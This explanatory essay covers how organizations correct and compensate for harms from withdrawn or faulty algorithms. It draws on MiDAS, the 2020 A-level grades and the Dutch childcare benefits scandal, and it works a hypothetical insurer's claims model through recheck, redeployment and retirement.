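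For 22 months, Michigan's MiDAS software accused people of unemployment benefit fraud without human review. *The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the state restored human review for new cases in August 2015 but left existing fraud findings, debts and wage deductions in force. People had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only after that, when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The state's auditor reviewed about 22,000 of the cases and found that about 93% did not involve fraud. Zinner's newsletter lists a bot as co-author, but it cites a federal appeals court opinion for these figures.

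England was much quicker to correct its A-level results, which decide university places. In 2020 the pandemic prevented the exams, so the regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust the grades that schools submitted. The results were published on August 13, and nearly 40% were lower than the school's grade. By August 17 the government had given students the school's grade, or the model's where that was higher. It could act quickly because it already had the schools' grades on file.

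### What remained of the A-level algorithm

Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Imprint* that even that correction was incomplete. They studied Bangladesh, where many students take A-levels through British exam boards. Starting in September 2020, they held 103 informal conversations, the first of them to build trust. From July 2021 they also interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, 44 of them twice.

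The boards had asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students in each subject, with no ties. They wanted the ranking because the algorithm couldn't work with ties, though they didn't tell the teachers this. The algorithm then adjusted the grades, partly using the school's past results. After worldwide protests, the boards withdrew the adjusted grades and promised that nobody would get less than the teacher's estimate. None of the 33 students ended up with a lower grade than before.

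But the boards used the estimates they already had. Every teacher told the researchers that they would have graded differently without the ranking. Many had also expected the algorithm to raise the grades they gave, because Bangladeshi teachers traditionally mark practice exams harshly to make students work harder. If a teacher had set an estimate low because they expected the algorithm to raise it, it presumably stayed low.

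Nobody regraded the students, so the study doesn't show how many grades the ranking changed or by how much. In the second round of interviews, the researchers also introduced their idea of an "imprint" before asking people to reflect on events, which may have encouraged agreement. The main finding is still convincing, because some teachers shared emails instructing them to rank without ties, and the boards never asked for new estimates.

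The insurer could make the same mistake by reopening a refused claim but leaving the model's damage estimate in the file. Reviewers should work from the original documents and not see anything the model produced.

### Owners rarely go back

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, 16 of them outside the United States. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. The researchers built a timeline of each case from news reports, court documents and other public sources.

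In most cases where an owner abandoned an algorithm already in use, researchers found no sign that the owner had reconsidered past decisions. Employers did not rescreen rejected résumés, for example, and officials did not reopen closed child welfare investigations. The exceptions included the A-level grades and a legal settlement in Idaho that protected the original home care budgets of people whose benefits an algorithm had cut. The Idaho lawyers had spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts.

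Compensation was also rare. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care an algorithm had severely cut, but nothing to hundreds of others in a similar position. No owner in the sample paid anyone for psychological or other non-material harm.

Johnson and colleagues don't give a count for "most", and they could have missed corrections owners made quietly. But they chose cases with plenty of public documentation. Owners under that much scrutiny are probably more likely than others to make amends, so the overall record may be worse.

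Abandoned products can also return under another name. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crime will happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. An insurer that finds a fault in a supplier's model should therefore tell the supplier and ask whether other customers have the same version.

### Six kinds of residue

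Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, sorts what remains after a withdrawal into six kinds and gives a question for recognizing each.

| Kind of debris | Question to ask | In the claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders distrust the organization, even if it never harmed them? | Customers who have never made a claim leave for another insurer |
| Accountability | Can the organization name who is responsible for repairs today? | The model's owner has changed jobs and nobody has taken over the complaints |
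| Capability | Could staff do the work competently without the system? | Reserve staff have lost speed or judgment |
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | The fraud model's training data includes the wrongful refusals |
| Procedural | Do routines still assume that the system's output exists? | A form requires a score, so staff type in zero |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from past decisions? | A family is still waiting to repair its roof |

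The questions are the most useful part, because an auditor can answer most of them from evidence. They also separate problems that different people have to fix. For example, an engineer can clean up the fraud model's data, but someone in claims has to pay the family.

Frimpong also proposes a protocol of 13 steps, numbered from zero:

0. Define what triggers a withdrawal, and authorize it formally.
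1. Preserve the system's outputs, decision logs and data.
2. Record what the system was for and how people actually used it.
3. Review incidents and near misses.
4. Check whether its outputs have contaminated other data.
5. Look for routines that still depend on it.
6. Assess whether staff have lost skill or judgment.
7. Assess lost trust and unfair effects.
8. Give people a way to challenge past decisions and obtain redress.
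9. Name someone responsible for the remaining risk.
10. Carry out the corrections.
11. Explain publicly what failed and what has changed.
12. Archive the lessons and build them into contracts and audits.

Each step lists the documents that would prove it happened. No step has a deadline, and the order is doubtful. If the insurer followed it literally, nobody would be responsible for the remaining risk until step 9, and a family with a wrongly refused claim would have to wait for a review of staff skills before getting redress. A better order would name the responsible person at the start and begin redress as soon as the records are safe.

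Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol, so there is no evidence yet that it works or of what it costs. One of the paper's two cases also gives the theory only weak support. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed a recruiting tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", and then dropped it. Frimpong acknowledges that any lasting influence on Amazon's hiring is an inference, because nobody has published evidence about it. Frimpong treats this lack of evidence as informative, but although it may show how little companies disclose, it doesn't show that the tool had a lasting influence.

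A harder problem is that organizations following the protocol create evidence against themselves. A company that keeps records of its bad decisions, analyzes them and names a responsible officer gives plaintiffs much of their case. Frimpong accepts this and doubts that many would volunteer, since the first company to be candid would face consequences that its competitors avoid. The proposed solution is for large buyers and regulators to require the protocol as a condition of a contract or license, and for the law to give some protection to good-faith disclosure. Aviation has similar reporting systems, which separate admitting an error from being punished for it. Frimpong expects that without such protection, only the organizations with the least to hide would take part.

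That seems right about incentives, but the protection needs limits. Frimpong would extend it to the preserved decisions as well as the incident review and the naming of a responsible officer. A customer may need those decisions to prove that a refusal was wrong. It would be fairer to protect what employees say in the review, so that they speak freely, and leave the decision records open to the people they concern. External enforcement can also produce complete paperwork with little substance, so whoever requires the protocol should check a sample of the actual corrections.

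### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Frimpong's other case has far better evidence. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud, with dual nationality as a risk factor. The authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments, which drove families into debt. Much of the harm came from those demands, so the cost of redress reflects the whole scandal, not just the algorithm.

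The government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims and expected there to be several thousand. By the end of 2025 it had recognized 43,753 victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (March 2026), a set of official answers to the Dutch lower house.

| Measure | Official figure |
|---|---|
| Total cost to the end of 2025 | About €6.9 billion |
| Expected final cost | Up to €11.6 billion |
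| Average payment after full assessment | About €40,400 |
| Objections still open at the end of 2025 | 8,703 |
| Court orders to decide by a set date | 17,937 |
| Orders where the agency missed the date | 14,083 (79%) |

Almost all the full assessments were complete by then, but parents can also claim for further losses. About 19,000 had done so by March, and the agency had settled about 3,300 of these claims.

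The government aims to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027, eight years after the algorithm went out of use, but it may miss that date. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that SGH, a foundation that handles many of the further claims, was completing about 300 a month and needed to complete at least 675. If 675 a month would be just enough to meet the deadline, SGH has roughly 10,000 claims left and, at 300 a month, would finish in mid-2029.

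Parents can instead use an online service that may make an offer within a month, about three times as fast as SGH. Four in five still choose SGH, where they can tell their story to someone. People falsely accused by an institution may want to be heard as well as compensated, and an online form is a poor way to hear them.

Redress can also go wrong. The government used a quick first test to decide who should get €30,000 before a full assessment. The test missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognized, about a third of the total. Wrong payments may be even more common. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 people who received compensation were not victims. At €30,000 or more each, that would be at least €600 million.

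The government treated parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their benefits without a warning letter. A record of the letters existed, but officials assumed it was incomplete, and those in charge blocked its use. Government auditors later found no reason to doubt its accuracy. The finance ministry responded that nobody can know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. Believing parents was reasonable when the record seemed unreliable, but checking a few hundred files against the letters in 2020 would have shown whether the record was reliable.

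Correcting the first decision doesn't correct the decisions that other institutions based on it. Some affected families lost custody of their children. The government had promised a new review of all those files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not take place for the time being.

### Rechecking 63,000 claims

The insurer's task is smaller, but it can still take months if nobody narrows down which decisions to review. Suppose no audit ran and the model's error rate stayed at 5% instead of 2% for 15 days. The model made 63,000 decisions in that time, including about 1,890 unidentified extra errors. The table assumes that all the extra errors are wrongful refusals among the 900 roof claims a day, 300 of which the model refused.

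| What the 40 staff recheck | Decisions | Working time | Wrong decisions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 63,000 | 45 days | About 3,150 |
| The affected group | 13,500 | About 10 days | About 2,160 |
| Refusals in the affected group | 4,500 | About 3 days | At least 1,890 |

The totals in the last column include errors that the model makes even when it is working properly. The insurer can narrow the search only if its records show the type of each claim and which release decided it. If it has only a list of names and outcomes, it has to recheck every claim.

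A full recheck would also introduce more errors than one limited to the affected group. If reviewers get 2% of claims wrong, they will change about 1,200 correct decisions in a full recheck, compared with about 230 in the narrower one. A second reviewer should therefore look at every claim where the first disagrees with the model, which adds about three days to the full recheck and less than two to the narrower one.

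The insurer should still test its assumption about where the fault lies. It can recheck a random sample of 400 of the 49,500 claims outside the group and expect about eight errors. If it finds 20, the fault extends further than the insurer assumed.

If an update caused the fault, the restored earlier version can narrow down which claims staff need to review. It would rescore all 63,000 claims. If the two versions have error rates of 5% and 2% and their errors are unrelated, they would disagree on about 4,300 claims, which staff could decide in just over three days. This won't work if the earlier version shares the fault.

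All these figures assume that the 40 staff only do rechecks. If they are also deciding the 900 new roof claims each day, they have time for only 500 rechecks a day, and rechecking the affected group takes 27 days instead of ten. If the whole model is off, they have no time for rechecks. Hiring temporary reviewers, or asking recently retired staff to help, may be the cheapest way to shorten the wait.

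Urgent cases should come first, as they do in the ordinary queue. The insurer should reopen the claims itself without waiting for appeals, because the customers who most need the money may be the least able to fight for it. When it finds a wrongful refusal, it should:

- pay the claim with interest, and cover costs that the refusal caused, such as a loan or a hotel
- tell the customer plainly that the insurer made a mistake
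- extend any appeal deadline that ran out in the meantime
- correct the result in every system on the dependency map and tell any outside company that received it
- remove the wrongful refusals from training data, and retrain the models that learned from them

Rechecking may also reveal claims that the model should have refused. The insurer should probably accept those losses. Asking customers to return money they have already spent on repairs would give a new group of people a grievance, and the Dutch case shows how much harm such demands can do.

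### Finding the cause

Under MANAGE 2.4, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, NIST advises documenting and reviewing any incident that leads to a bypass or shutdown, to understand its causes and effects and whether the system could return. The first explanation is seldom enough. Suppose the engineers discover that the scanning supplier had changed its form for roof claims, so the policy's start date arrived blank. Repairing the form would stop these refusals, but the next blank field would cause the same trouble because two other weaknesses would remain: the model refused claims with a missing date when it should have passed them to a person, and, with no audit, nobody noticed for 15 days.

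Each of these causes needs its own remedy and owner. The review should also cover how well the stop went, including how long the manager took to decide and whether any refusals went out afterwards.

To confirm the cause, engineers should reproduce the fault. They can run 50 known wrongful refusals through a separate copy of the faulty release and check that it refuses them again. Then they fill in only the missing date and rerun the claims. If the refusals disappear, the explanation is probably right. If the copy approves the claims in the first run, something in the live system differed from the copy, and any fix would be a guess.

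### Conditions for returning to service

NIST leaves each organization to set its own criteria for redeployment. For the claims model, a reproduced fault is the first sensible condition.

The fix then has to work on the claims that the model got wrong. The recheck has already identified at least 1,890 of these, with correct answers. Engineers can use half during development and keep the rest for the final test, so that they don't tailor the fix to the examples they have seen. They also need a sample of claims that the model decided correctly, including valid refusals, because a model that approved everything would pass a test made up only of wrongful refusals.

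While the reserve staff are still deciding the 900 roof claims a day, the repaired model can score the same claims without affecting the decisions. This gives 1,800 comparisons in two days at almost no extra cost. If the staff and the model each get 2% of claims wrong, they should disagree on about 70. If the model still gets 16% wrong, they will disagree on more than 300.

After that, the model can return to a small part of the work. For five days it might decide 90 roof claims a day, with staff checking each decision before the letter goes out. The checking takes fewer than three people. A healthy model would make about nine errors in the 450 claims. If the insurer sets the limit at 18 errors, it will rarely reject a healthy model and will catch one with a 5% error rate about six times in seven. The insurer can then increase the model's share of claims in steps, as in any staged release.

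Closer monitoring should continue for at least a month after the full return and include a month-end. The daily audit should have a separate alarm for roof claims. An hourly count of blank start dates, which caused the fault, would also be worthwhile because it would reveal a repeat long before an audit found the refusals.

Finally, the two people who decide on restarts, the head of claims and someone from risk management, have to approve the return by name. They should see the test results, the release number, a list of known remaining faults, and the limits that would trigger another stop, because they can't judge whether the problem is fixed from a message saying it is.

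The insurer needn't finish redress before the model returns. If the model takes back the roof claims after ten days, the staff will have rechecked 5,000 of the 13,500 decisions and can finish the rest in about six more days, so redress takes 16 days instead of 27. The time saved is a good reason to return a model that has passed its tests, but it also puts pressure on the approvers to accept one that hasn't.

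### When to retire the system instead

If the model can't meet these conditions, the insurer should retire it. There may never be a clear moment of failure, because engineers can always propose one more fix, so the insurer should set a limit in advance, such as two failed attempts or 60 days.

Retirement is usually the better choice if nobody can reproduce the fault, because the same failure could return without warning. It also makes sense if the repaired model would need so much checking that it saved little work. A model may still be useful if only its refusals need a human decision, but not if every decision needs checking. If the supplier plans to withdraw the underlying model in three months, it would be better to test the replacement than to repair the current model.

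Some repairs change a system so much that it becomes a different system. After investigators found flaws in Epic's sepsis prediction model, which several hundred US hospitals used, the company replaced the model's inputs and changed what it predicted, as Johnson and colleagues describe. An organization that makes such changes should properly retire the old system and approve the new one from scratch, because the old test results no longer apply.

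Making a model more accurate doesn't resolve an objection to the system's purpose. If a landlord's tenants don't want facial recognition at their front door, fewer mistakes won't satisfy them, and may make the surveillance more effective. Engineers also can't repair a system that the law forbids. In these cases the organization should retire the system even if it works as designed.

The insurer still needs to recheck past decisions if it retires the model permanently. Retirement may make this harder, because the engineers who understand the model move to other work and the project's budget ends. Before approving the retirement, the insurer should set aside reviewers and money for redress, and it should keep a named person in charge until every wrongly refused customer has an answer.
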